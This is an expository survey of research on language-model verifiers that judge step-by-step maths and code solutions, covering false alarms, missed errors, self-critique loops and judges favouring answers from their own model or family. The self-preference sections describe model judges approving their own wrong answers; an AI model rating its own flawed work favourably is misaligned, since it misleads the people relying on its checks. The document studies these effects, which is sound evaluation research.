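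The formula therefore overstates the loss, at least on this benchmark. Part of the gap may arise because flawless solutions are shorter than average, or because correct steps in flawed solutions attract more false alarms. The clustering of false alarms within a solution probably explains some of it too. GPT-5 still rejected 14% of the flawless solutions, although it wrongly rejected fewer than 6% of the correct steps.

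False alarms also tend to recur when a verifier checks the same work again. Kong and colleagues ran their trained verifier eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. A single run accepted 81.4% of valid proofs. If the runs were independent, all eight would have accepted about 19% of valid proofs, but they accepted 79.4%. The verifier evidently rejected the same valid proofs on nearly every run. A majority vote over many runs would remove few of these false alarms, since it only cancels mistakes that vary from run to run.

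The share of a critic's rejections that are false also depends on how often the solver makes mistakes. Suppose a critic catches 80% of wrong steps and wrongly rejects 3% of correct ones. If 11.2% of steps are wrong, as in the data that Ye and colleagues used, about 77% of its rejections will be justified. If a better solver gets only 1% of its steps wrong, only about 21% of the same critic's rejections will be justified, so most of the errors it reports will be false.

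### What a false alarm costs

The damage from a false rejection depends on what happens next. Stechly and colleagues tested a loop in which GPT-4 proposed an answer, checked it and, if it rejected the answer, used its own critique to try again. The loop ran until GPT-4 accepted an answer, for up to 15 rounds. Each task had 100 problems.

| Task | Correct on the first guess | Correct after the loop | Loop with a reliable checker |
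|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Blocksworld (planning moves of blocks) | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Blocksworld with its terms disguised | 4% | 0% | 10% |

In three of the four tasks, accuracy was lower after the critique loop than on the first guess. The drops of two and four problems could be chance, but the drop in graph colouring is clear. The verifier there rejected almost every correct colouring, so it discarded right answers along with wrong ones, and the later attempts were often worse. Accuracy improved in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 wrongly rejected only 15.5% of correct plans.

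The last column shows the results when a program checked each answer and told GPT-4 only whether it was right or wrong. Also giving it details of the error helped a lot in Blocksworld (87%) but made little difference in the other tasks. The loop's main problem therefore seems to have been wrong verdicts rather than a lack of detailed criticism. When Stechly and colleagues let GPT-4 reason step by step before each verdict, the loop solved 32% of the Game of 24 problems but none of the colouring ones.

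False alarms matter less when a developer uses the verifier to pick one good solution from many. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that missed errors limit how good the chosen solution can be, while false alarms mainly increase the number of candidates needed. If so, a strict verifier is often the right choice. For example, a developer whose verifier rejects 46% of flawless solutions at random would need fewer than twice as many candidates to get the same number of flawless solutions accepted.

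Generating more candidates makes up for false alarms only if the alarms fall more or less at random. If a verifier always rejects closed intervals in a proof about Borel sets, it will reject every candidate that uses them, leaving only proofs that take a different approach. Short solutions will also be more likely to pass, because long ones have more steps that could be wrongly rejected. When a person has to follow up each rejection, as in code review, every false alarm wastes time, even if the alarms are random.

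### Alarms that may be right

Some of the apparent false alarms from strict verifiers may be real errors that the labels miss. How likely this is depends on where the labels come from.

Some apparent false alarms may be real errors that the labels miss, especially when a solution is labelled correct because its final answer is right. *Right Is Not Enough* describes solutions by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems with definite answers. The models got 117 answers right, but graduate students in mathematics found the reasoning sound in only 49.6% of those cases. They found no sound reasoning behind the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A perfect verifier of reasoning would have rejected 59 of the 117 solutions, and anyone who labelled solutions by their answers would have counted all of those rejections as false alarms.

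The reply is weaker when people have labelled each step. All of GPT-5's false alarms on *Hard2Verify* could be real errors only if the annotators had overlooked an error in about one of every 18 steps they marked correct. This is unlikely, because each label went through three rounds of review. The annotators were also told to reject steps that lacked sufficient support, so GPT-5 can't simply have been enforcing a stricter standard of proof.

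The dispute over the 94 rejections that Kong and colleagues call too strict is mostly about convention. Mathematicians leave out routine steps, and how much they may leave out depends on the reader. An examiner marking a student's proof might agree with GPT-5.5 on some of these rejections, but a researcher reading a paper probably wouldn't. The rejections are false alarms by the standard of the experts who labelled the proofs, which is the relevant one for anyone who wants a verifier to replace them.

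Code allows a more direct test because programs can be run. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on additional tests that GPT-4o wrote from the task description. They overturned the rejection if both versions passed and behaved the same, or if the original passed and the fix didn't. Averaged over the five models, the rate of wrong rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. So in most wrong rejections, the model's fix either made no difference that the tests could detect or made the program worse.

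This check is partly circular, because the benchmark's tests help define which programs count as correct. Those tests can also miss a rare input that would justify the model's objection, and Jin and Chen acknowledge that a task description may have more than one valid reading. But a model that rejects a program for a real fault should usually be able to write a fix that makes a difference.

The defence fails completely for graph colouring, because a program checks every link and a correct colouring has no hidden gap for GPT-4 to have noticed. No program can check written proofs this way. The best available test for them would be to show a disputed step and the verifier's objection to experts who don't know the original label, and ask whether the objection is right.

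## Why do critics approve wrong steps in confident prose?

A verifier can approve a wrong step without writing anything false. Its critique of step 3 of the shirt solution might read, "The step carries out the division from step 2 and obtains 48." This describes the step accurately, but the verifier never did the division.

### How an approval goes wrong

The table gives four wrong steps and, for each, an approval that sounds competent.

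| What the critic does | Wrong step | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Restates the step | 40 / 0.8 = 48. | "The step carries out the division from step 2 and obtains 48." |
| Follows the solution's route | The discount was 20%, so the original price is 40 dollars plus 20%, or 48 dollars. | "20% of 40 is 8, and 40 + 8 = 48, so the price is right." |
| Trusts the final answer | Cancel the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. | "16/64 does equal 1/4, so the step is correct." |
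| Accepts a familiar argument with a gap | x² = 5x, so dividing by x gives x = 5. | "Dividing both sides by x is standard and gives x = 5." |

A restatement is fairly easy to recognize because it adds no number or fact to the solution. In two cases in *Hard2Verify*, the verifier Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, failed to question what a step claimed. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. (For example, x² and x are equal at x = 1, but they are different functions.) Seed-OSS-36B approved the step without mentioning the generalization.

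A critic that repeats the solution's calculation does more work but starts from the same wrong premise. Adding 20% to 40 does give 48, so the wrong answer appears correct. Taking 20% off 48 dollars exposes the mistake, because it gives 38.40 dollars, not 40.

A right answer can hide a wrong step. When Rahman and colleagues showed a verifier the correct answer, it approved flawed steps that led to it. In *Right Is Not Enough*, human annotators attributed 34.1% of the cases of flawed reasoning they found mainly to guessing, such as assuming that a pattern in a few examples always holds. Such guesses are often right, so a critic that judges the steps by the answer would probably miss them.

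Gaps are probably the hardest errors to see because each line of the argument may be true. Dividing x² = 5x by x is valid only if x is not 0, so the step loses the solution x = 0. The other example in *Hard2Verify* is a more advanced gap. Claude Sonnet 4 cited Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which describes how evenly the fractional parts of an irrational number's multiples are spread. It then covered only some of the cases its proof needed. Seed-OSS-36B approved the step, but the human annotators rejected it for the missing case and for not explaining how the theorem applied.

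Sometimes the critic finds the flaw and approves the work anyway. *QEDBENCH* (2026) tested models as graders of university-level proofs and inspected runs in which they could write an analysis before or after their grade. The analyses often identified substantial mathematical flaws, but the graders still gave passing or overly generous scores. Restricting the grades to pass or fail didn't remove the leniency. The graders evidently had enough room to reason but didn't base their grades on the flaws they found.

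The text of an approval shows which checks it leaves out, but not which checks the verifier made internally, because a critique may not faithfully describe how the verifier reached its verdict.

### Two early measurements

Researchers measured how often language models miss errors before step verifiers that write critiques were common. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, October 2023) reported a test in which GPT-4 wrote and checked plans for Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. A conventional program determined which plans were valid. In the final evaluation, GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans (84%) and rejected only one of the 55 valid ones.

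The 84% overstates how often GPT-4 accepts an invalid plan, because the test selected for acceptance. GPT-4 kept proposing plans until it approved one or had tried 15 times, and Valmeekam and colleagues evaluated its verdict only on the last plan. It averaged 3.48 plans per problem, so it must have rejected about 248 earlier plans that the 84% leaves out. If all of those were invalid, it accepted only about 13% of the invalid plans it saw. The true rate lies between these two figures.

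The error rate among approved plans still matters to anyone who uses such a loop, because those are the plans they receive. GPT-4 approved 92 plans, and 41% of them were invalid. Even a verifier that catches most errors can eventually approve a wrong answer if the solver keeps submitting them.

A month later, in *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how well language models check single steps. Their dataset has 4,640 short arguments covering 232 kinds of fallacy, with ten fallacious and ten correct examples of each. One fallacious argument runs: if you have a pinna (the outer ear), you can hear; you don't have one; therefore you can't hear. Experts turned such arguments into correct ones with as few changes as possible, so the two versions look much alike.

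The models only had to classify each step as correct or incorrect. GPT-4 was right 87.7% of the time and GPT-3.5 81.0%, while most of the others scored between 60% and 80%. Guessing would score 50%. These accuracies combine correct and fallacious steps, so they don't show what share of the errors each model missed. Half of the examples were fallacious, so GPT-4 could have missed between none and about a quarter of those.

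Most models had more trouble with errors of logical form than with errors of content. GPT-3.5 scored 74.1% on formal fallacies and 87.9% on informal ones. An argument such as the one about ears has the same "if, then, therefore" wording as a valid one, which may be why models accept it. GPT-4 did about equally well on both kinds (88.2% and 87.2%), so this weakness was already disappearing in the strongest model of 2023.

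### Missed errors in harder mathematics

*Hard2Verify* studied the same question on olympiad problems, using solutions from three of the strongest models of 2025. Annotators marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as wrong (42%). The table shows how six verifiers judged the steps. The third column gives the percentage of approved steps that were wrong, calculated from the published rates.

| Verifier | Wrong steps approved | Approvals that were wrong | Flawed solutions approved |
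|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.3% | 14% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4% | 15% | 9.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.3% | 23% | 20.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.3% | 29% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 39% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.9% | 40% | 83.5% |

Approval from GPT-4.1 or Llama-3.3-70B was weak evidence that a step was correct. The chance that a step was wrong fell only from 42% before checking to 39% after GPT-4.1 approved it.

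The step rates depend partly on how *Hard2Verify* counts errors. A step that builds on an earlier error also counts as wrong, so a flawed solution contains about five wrong steps on average. A verifier that misses the original error is likely to approve the steps that follow from it, so one oversight can count several times. But catching any one wrong step is enough to reject the solution.

A critic can therefore reject a flawed solution and still miss an error in it. When GPT-5 labelled every step, it rejected 94% of the flawed solutions, but its first objection was to the first real error in only about 68% of them (calculated from published averages). In roughly another quarter, it either objected to a step before the first error or approved that error and caught a later one.

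Models that were better at math tended to catch more errors, and the weaker ones approved nearly everything. This fits Kong and colleagues' finding that better provers reject more invalid proofs. A verifier that can't work out what should follow from a step has no specific reason to object to it. But weak models can also be too strict. Llama-3-8B rejected most of the error-free grade-school solutions in ProcessBench.

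Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased balanced F1, the measure ProcessBench uses, from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120b and from 59.7 to 70.9 for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. A majority vote over 4 to 16 quick runs of the smaller model scored hardly better than one run, evidently because the quick runs tended to miss the same errors.

Asking for a verdict on every step, instead of only the index of the first wrong one, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 for finding the first error from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. *Hard2Verify* suggests that the request forces a closer inspection of each step, which helps only models capable of it.

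These verifiers date from 2025, but newer models still miss many errors, as Kong and colleagues' test on university proofs showed. Judges of whole proofs also miss errors, even when they have a correct reference proof and the rubric that human graders use. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave both to three inexpensive judges and tested them on a benchmark of 1,000 graded proofs. The human graders agreed with 85.5% of the judges' unanimous passes, so about one in seven was wrong. A step verifier usually has neither a reference nor a rubric.

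A judge can also detect that a proof fails without recognizing the reason. On one graph theory topic in *GTBench* (2026), human experts classified the main kind of failure as hallucination, while a language-model judge classified it as a wrong algorithm in the same answers. According to the paper, this is consistent with the judge struggling to detect subtle errors of definition in long proofs.

### What the critic is told to look for

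*Right Is Not Enough* offers a way to examine how instructions affect missed errors. It reports each judge's F1 at spotting flawed solutions, not the share that the judge missed. But F1 depends only on three counts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{2c + m + a},$$

where $c$ is the number of flawed solutions caught, $m$ the number missed and $a$ the number of false alarms. One part of the dataset has 56 solutions, 26 of them flawed and 30 sound. With those totals fixed, often only one set of whole numbers gives the published score.

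The reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 37.84, which implies that it caught 7 flawed solutions, missed 19 and raised 4 false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 7 and raised 9 false alarms. QwQ-32B was also one of the two models that wrote the solutions, so some of its leniency may have been towards its own work.

The counts for Gemini 2.0 Flash under four sets of instructions are more informative:

| Instructions | Flawed solutions missed (of 26) | Sound solutions rejected (of 30) |
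|---|---|---|
| Judge the whole solution | 10 | 9 |
| Judge each step | 10 | 11 |
| Judge the whole solution, with a list of error types | 4 | 12 |
| Judge each step, with a list of error types | 4 | 10 |

Judging step by step did not change the number of missed errors. The list of error types, which included guessing, circular reasoning and misused inequalities, reduced missed errors from 10 to 4 and added only a few false alarms. The counts are small, but they fit the view that a critic is more likely to miss kinds of error it isn't looking for.

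The baseline may have been unusually lenient because its prompt asked the judge for an analysis "explaining how the proof correctly solves the problem". A judge that follows this instruction literally will defend the solution. But the same prompt also told the judge to verify that the proof supported all its claims.

Other evidence is less favourable to lists. Hong and colleagues found that giving models the definitions of fallacies didn't seem to improve their recognition of them. Their study differed in that the models answered only yes or no, and the dataset has equal numbers of correct and fallacious steps. On a set where most solutions are flawed, an instruction that only makes a judge stricter will raise its F1. This can't fully explain Gemini 2.0 Flash's improvement, since its false alarms barely increased, but it could explain much of the gain on the harder problems. The best score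 on the 62 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad was 97.52, which a judge would also get by rejecting everything if 59 of the solutions were flawed.

### Re-solving the problem or testing the answer

The most direct way to check an answer is to solve the problem again and compare. *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this with checking the answer without re-solving the problem. Three small models checked their own answers to 500 problems from the MATH set, and the table shows their first check of each answer. The last column is $d'$, the measure of discrimination used above for code review, calculated here from the other two columns.

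| Model | Method | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Re-solve | 87.3% | 67.0% | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Check without re-solving | 77.3% | 78.2% | 1.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | Re-solve | 90.2% | 67.4% | 1.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | Check without re-solving | 76.2% | 70.1% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Re-solve | 91.2% | 56.7% | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Check without re-solving | 82.8% | 68.0% | 1.4 |

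Re-solving confirmed more answers, both right and wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 43.3% of its wrong answers when it solved the problem again, compared with 32.0% when it checked them another way. Ma and colleagues suggest that a model re-solving a problem is more influenced by the solution it has just read and tends to repeat it, as in the example of adding 20% to 40.

Checking without re-solving caught more errors mainly because it rejected more answers, both correct and incorrect. Its $d'$ was never higher, and for Qwen2-7B it was clearly lower. So these results show only that it is less biased towards approval, not that it is a better test. A developer who worries more about missed errors than false alarms might still prefer it.

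Its overall accuracy was also much lower, at 58% to 66% against 73% to 80% for re-solving. For all three models, this is below both of the method's rates in the table. The overall figure apparently includes the checks a model makes after a failed first attempt, which must have been less accurate.

*SVSR* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that answers questions about images. The paper compares deriving the answer directly with proof by contradiction, which assumes a claim is false and shows that this leads to an impossibility. Direct derivation was more accurate overall but biased towards confirming the answer, while proof by contradiction gave more balanced verdicts. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, and its description closely follows that of Ma and colleagues, whom it cites, so it adds little independent support.

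When Qian and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use both methods, the share of its own errors that it caught rose from 48.2% to 69.2%. Since the training examples alternated between the methods at random, the gain doesn't show which of them helped.

These models all checked whole answers. The method is harder to apply to a step that has no answer to put back into the problem, but a step verifier could still use it on some steps. For a claim that an equality holds everywhere, it could test a second point, which would have exposed the error that Seed-OSS-36B approved. For x² = 5x, it could substitute 0 and find that x = 5 is not the only solution. Re-deriving the step by dividing by x would miss x = 0 again.

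### Does fluent writing make a critic lenient?

In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver of the three. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed the largest share of errors in solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At first glance, these results seem to support what many readers of model-written mathematics suspect, that critics mistake polish for correctness.

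These are only correlations. A stronger solver probably writes more fluently, but it also makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its remaining errors are subtler. Even a critic that ignored style completely would miss a larger share of them than of a weaker solver's errors.

Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that presents the same mathematics in different prose. The experimenter would rewrite step 3 of the shirt solution as "Carrying out the division, we immediately obtain the original price: 40 / 0.8 = 48", and do the same to a correct version that ends in 50. The critic would then judge the original and rewritten versions of both steps. The correct versions are needed because polish might make the critic more willing to accept any step, right or wrong. Suppose polish raised the acceptance of wrong steps from 20% to 35% and of correct steps from 90% to 95%. Then $d'$ would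 hardly change, falling from about 2.1 to 2.0, and the main effect would be a greater willingness to accept steps, which a stricter threshold could largely offset. If polish raised acceptance only for wrong steps, the critic would be worse at telling the two apart, and no threshold would fix that.

Experiments of this type on other tasks show that presentation can change verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues shifted verdicts in favour of a summary by padding it, and in *Grounded but Not Immune* an added claim swayed judges of an agent's work. Since only the presentation changed, these effects are causal. However, the summaries had no wrong answer to detect, and the agent's judges were inspecting a record of actions. These results make it plausible that length and assertion also affect step verifiers, but the effect could be much larger or smaller when the critic can recompute the result.

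In proofs, style is hard to vary without changing the mathematics. "Case 2 follows by a similar argument" is fluent but leaves out a proof. The annotators for *Hard2Verify* had to check that such an argument carried over before accepting the step. If a rewriter replaces three lines of algebra with "clearly", a strict annotator may change the label from correct to incorrect. Formatting and expressions of certainty are easier to vary because a rewriter can leave every equation in place.

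### Does a critic's confidence predict its accuracy?

A critic's confidence can show in its wording, in the probability it assigns to its verdict, or in how often it repeats that verdict. These can differ, so a verifier might write "this is clearly correct" while giving the word "correct" a probability of only 0.55.

A developer can test any measure of a critic's confidence by grouping the verdicts by confidence and counting how many in each group are right. If the confidence is well calibrated, about 90% of the verdicts made with 90% confidence are correct. The developer has to count approvals and rejections separately, because on a set where 95% of steps are correct, a critic that approves everything with 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated but never catches an error.

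Agreement between different judges is some evidence that a proof is correct. In the benchmark that Grayzel used, passes were more reliable when all three judges had to agree than when two were enough, but the two-judge rule accepted more of the proofs that humans had passed (91.2%). Agreement between repeated runs of one verifier is weaker evidence because the runs can all miss the same error, as the votes by gpt-oss-20b suggest.

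The inspected cases give some reason to distrust the wording of an approval. Seed-OSS-36B accepted an unproved generalization without mentioning it, so its critique gave readers no warning at that point. The graders in *QEDBENCH* recorded serious flaws but still passed the proofs. A critique that describes a serious flaw and then approves the step is therefore worth sending back for a second check. If a critique mentions no such flaw, that is only weak evidence that the step is right.

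## Do critics favour solutions from their own model family?

Developers often check a model's solutions with the same model or another from its family. If a shirt costs 40 dollars after a 20% discount, a solver might add 20% to 40 and give the original price as 48 dollars instead of 50. A verifier built on the same model may make the same mistake and approve the answer. In several experiments, models accepted more wrong answers from themselves or models in their family than from other models. Researchers disagree about how much of this is favouritism, and almost all the evidence comes from verdicts on whole answers, not single steps.

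### What a verifier adds to a solver

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, rate a verifier by how much it improves a solver. Suppose a developer keeps sampling solutions until the verifier accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the accuracy of the pair equals the verifier's precision, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. The verifier gain is this precision minus the solver's own accuracy $A$:

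$$\mathrm{Gain} = \frac{A\,t}{A\,t + (1-A)\,f} - A,$$

where $t$ is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts and $f$ is the share of wrong ones that it accepts.

If a solver is 60% accurate and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, the precision is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08), or 87%, a gain of about 27 points over the solver's accuracy. If the verifier accepts 50% of the wrong answers, the precision is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.20), or 73%, and the gain is about 13 points. A verifier that accepts everything has a gain of zero.

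The gain depends on $t$ and $f$ only through their ratio. A verifier that accepts 45% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones also gains 27 points, but the solver needs about 3.2 attempts per accepted answer instead of 1.6. The gain can't exceed the solver's error rate, so no verifier can add more than 5 points to a solver that is right 95% of the time.

Lu and colleagues compared the gains predicted by the formula with those from actual resampling for 144 pairs of solver and verifier, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. The two agreed better after ten attempts than after three, as expected if the formula describes the limit of many attempts.

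### Stronger solvers accept more of their own mistakes

The main experiment used 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks that included competition mathematics, Sudoku and graduate-level science. Each verifier read a problem and an answer, reasoned about it, and wrote "correct" or "incorrect" in a box. The researchers scored each verdict by whether the final answer was right, so a verifier got credit for approving a right answer reached by faulty reasoning.

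Lu and colleagues divided the results into self-verification, verification of siblings' answers and verification across families. They counted the base version of a model and its post-trained version (trained further to follow instructions or reason) as different families, so a post-trained Llama model checking a base Llama model counts as cross-family verification. Their DeepSeek family consists of Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its R1 model. Some of the pairs counted as cross-family are therefore related, which probably makes the measured differences between the settings smaller.

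Among the 21 post-trained models, better solvers were also more accurate verifiers overall. But they accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, and a slightly smaller share from other families. Self-verification produced the smallest gains and cross-family verification the largest. For the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the gain from self-verification was close to zero.

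Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions resembled their own, both within and across model families. Lu and colleagues measured resemblance by converting both models' solutions into numerical representations and comparing them. Across families, the gain fell as resemblance rose, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

Reasoning training sharpened the contrast. The researchers compared the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after post-training, which made them much better at solving problems, especially Qwen3. When the trained models verified their own answers, they rejected fewer correct ones but accepted more wrong ones, and their gain on these answers fell. Their gain on other families' answers rose, again most for Qwen3.

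One reason may be that reasoning models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already removed the mistakes it can detect, a second check by the same model will find few more.

Part of this pattern could arise without favouritism. A strong solver makes most of its mistakes on hard problems, where any verifier would struggle. Its own solutions therefore contain mostly hard-to-catch mistakes, while those of weaker models also contain easy ones. In *Hard2Verify*, every verifier compared, including the weakest solver itself, caught the weakest solver's errors most easily. A strong solver's high accuracy also leaves less room for checking to improve its results.

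### The same errors judged by six verifiers

A fairer test gives the same wrong answers to several verifiers. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with six open vision-language models and five sets of medical questions about images. It collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had every model judge every answer, giving 122,364 judgements. Each verifier saw the image, the question and the answer in a fresh conversation, without the name of the model that wrote the answer.

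The raw acceptance rates would still be misleading, because some verifiers accept almost anything and some models' mistakes are more convincing than others. The researchers separated these effects with a regression that, in simplified form, is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_v + b_g + c_d + s_v\,\mathbb{1}[v=g].$$

Here $p$ is the probability that verifier $v$ accepts a wrong answer by model $g$ on dataset $d$. The term $a_v$ captures how lenient the verifier is, $b_g$ how convincing the model's mistakes are, and $c_d$ the effect of the dataset. The last term applies only when the verifier wrote the answer. The full statistical model also accounts for questions and answers that are unusually easy to accept, and for questions on which a particular verifier is unusually lenient.

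The odds ratio $e^{s_v}$ is 1 if the verifier is as likely to accept its own mistakes as comparable mistakes by others. The last column below is calculated from this ratio and gives the share of its own mistakes that a verifier would accept if it accepted half of comparable mistakes by others.

| Verifier | Odds ratio | Own mistakes accepted, if 50% for others |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 70% |
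| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 76% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 84% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 90% |

All six effects are far too large to be chance. However, the verifiers may favour their own answers, whether right or wrong. In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues used 1,200 answers, half of them correct. On average, the verifiers accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers, by about 10 percentage points when the answers were correct and about 18 points when they were wrong. So a general preference accounts for part of the effect. The extra leniency towards their own mistakes averaged 7 points, but it came largely from Gemma-4-E4B, whose difference was 26 points. For Phi-4-Multimodal the difference was −7 points, and for three of the six verifiers the uncertainty range included zero.

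These verifiers also performed poorly. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers they accepted and the share of wrong answers they rejected, was about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that can barely tell right answers from wrong ones has little to judge by except how plausible an answer seems. The effect may be smaller in mathematics, where a verifier can often recompute the result.

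### Recognition, familiarity or a shared mistake

If a verifier approves its own claim that 40 / 0.8 = 48 but rejects the same mistake from an unrelated model, it may have recognized its own style, found the wording familiar, or made the same mistake again. Hiding or changing the style should help if the verifier recognized its own work, but a repeated mistake would require a verifier with different weaknesses or a different kind of check.

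The self-recognition account comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare their own summaries of news articles with others. GPT-4 could tell its summaries from those of people and other models 73.5% of the time. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles raised their accuracy to over 90%. Across the trained models, those better at recognizing their own summaries also favoured them more.

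Panickssery and colleagues point out that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition caused the preference, but they did look for other causes. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing summaries by length, followed the same trend, and the judges didn't prefer the retrained models' summaries, so better writing can't explain the preference. In one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also switched their preference when the researchers swapped the labels showing which model wrote each summary. The swap had no clear effect in the other dataset or for Llama 2. The study also can't show whether recognition leads a verifier to miss errors, because summaries have no wrong answer to detect.

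Under the familiarity account, a judge can favour its own text without recognising it, because models tend to find their own text predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) grouped answers by how predictable the judge found them and concluded that predictability mattered rather than authorship. But in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured their own output among the texts they found most predictable. The measure, which exceeds 1 when a judge favours itself, was 1.48 on coding problems and 1.03 on health questions. On the coding problems, it reached 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own.

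Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether familiarity extends to a whole family. Their judges came from Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, compared pairs of answers to general prompts, and never judged their own output. The obvious measure would compare how often a Qwen judge picks Qwen answers with how often it picks others. That made Qwen look very biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased, but mainly because Qwen's answers were good and Yi's were weak. The researchers instead held the answers fixed and compared judges:

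$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f),$$

where $P(j,f)$ is the average support that judge family $j$ gives to answers from family $f$. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and the other three judges gave them 0.544, a difference of about 7.6 points. Yi's difference was also 7.6 points, Gemma's 8.4 and Llama's 3.4.

Judges found text from their own family much easier to predict, giving each token a typical probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for text from other families. Adding this predictability to the statistical model shrank the same-family effect by 61%. The analysis can't establish that predictability caused that part of the effect, and the rest remains unexplained. Not every family shows the effect. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own family, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

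*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest support for the shared-mistake account. A judge that prefers its own inferior answer to a better one may simply be bad at that question. To account for this, the study replaced the judge's answer with an equally inferior answer from another model and asked the same judge again. The bias is the probability that the judge prefers its own inferior answer to the better one, minus the probability that it prefers the other model's inferior answer to the better one. If a judge picks its own wrong answer 40% of the time and the other model's wrong answer 35% of the time, only 5 percentage points are self-preference.

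Roytburg and colleagues applied this to four earlier studies, including that of Panickssery and colleagues. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that those methods measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. But the average hides a trend. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the preference that remained grew with the size of the Qwen2.5 judge:

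| Judge size (billion parameters) | Chose its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judges were close to guessing, and it made no difference whose answer they saw. The largest judge chose its own inferior answer less often, but more than half of those choices were specific to its own text. This fits what Lu and colleagues found for strong solvers. However, AlpacaEval has no answer key, and a panel of three other models decided which answer was inferior, so some of the largest judge's apparent preference for its own text could be a legitimate difference of opinion.

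Jin and colleagues also compared a verifier's own mistakes with other models' mistakes, and still found large effects. The two studies may differ because models can get the same question wrong in different ways. A verifier finds its own mistake plausible enough to make, but it might never make another model's mistake. When Jin and colleagues had the models solve the questions again without seeing their first answers, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the original mistake or were compatible with it, and only 8.3% were correct. The verifiers would therefore have had good reason to approve the original answers even without recognizing them as their own.

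A more decisive experiment would use cases where two models made exactly the same mistake. If a verifier accepted both versions equally often, the shared mistake would explain its leniency. If it accepted only its own, the wording would have to matter. A limited search found no such experiment. A close substitute is to paraphrase the answers, as *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) does. When Roytburg and colleagues re-ran that set-up with their baseline, two of the judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, no longer favoured themselves, but Llama-4-Scout still did, by 6.5 points.

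### Judging text from an earlier turn

A model may also judge a text more leniently because of where the text appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote patches for real software problems and then rated how likely each patch was to be correct. In one condition, the patch appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In others, it appeared in the model's own reply, either the one containing the rating or an earlier one.

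When the patch was in the user's message, the probability that a working patch got a higher rating than a failing one was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's earlier reply and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in one reply. The ratings rose mainly for failing patches. Neither simply telling the model that it had written the patch nor giving it more room to reason had much effect.

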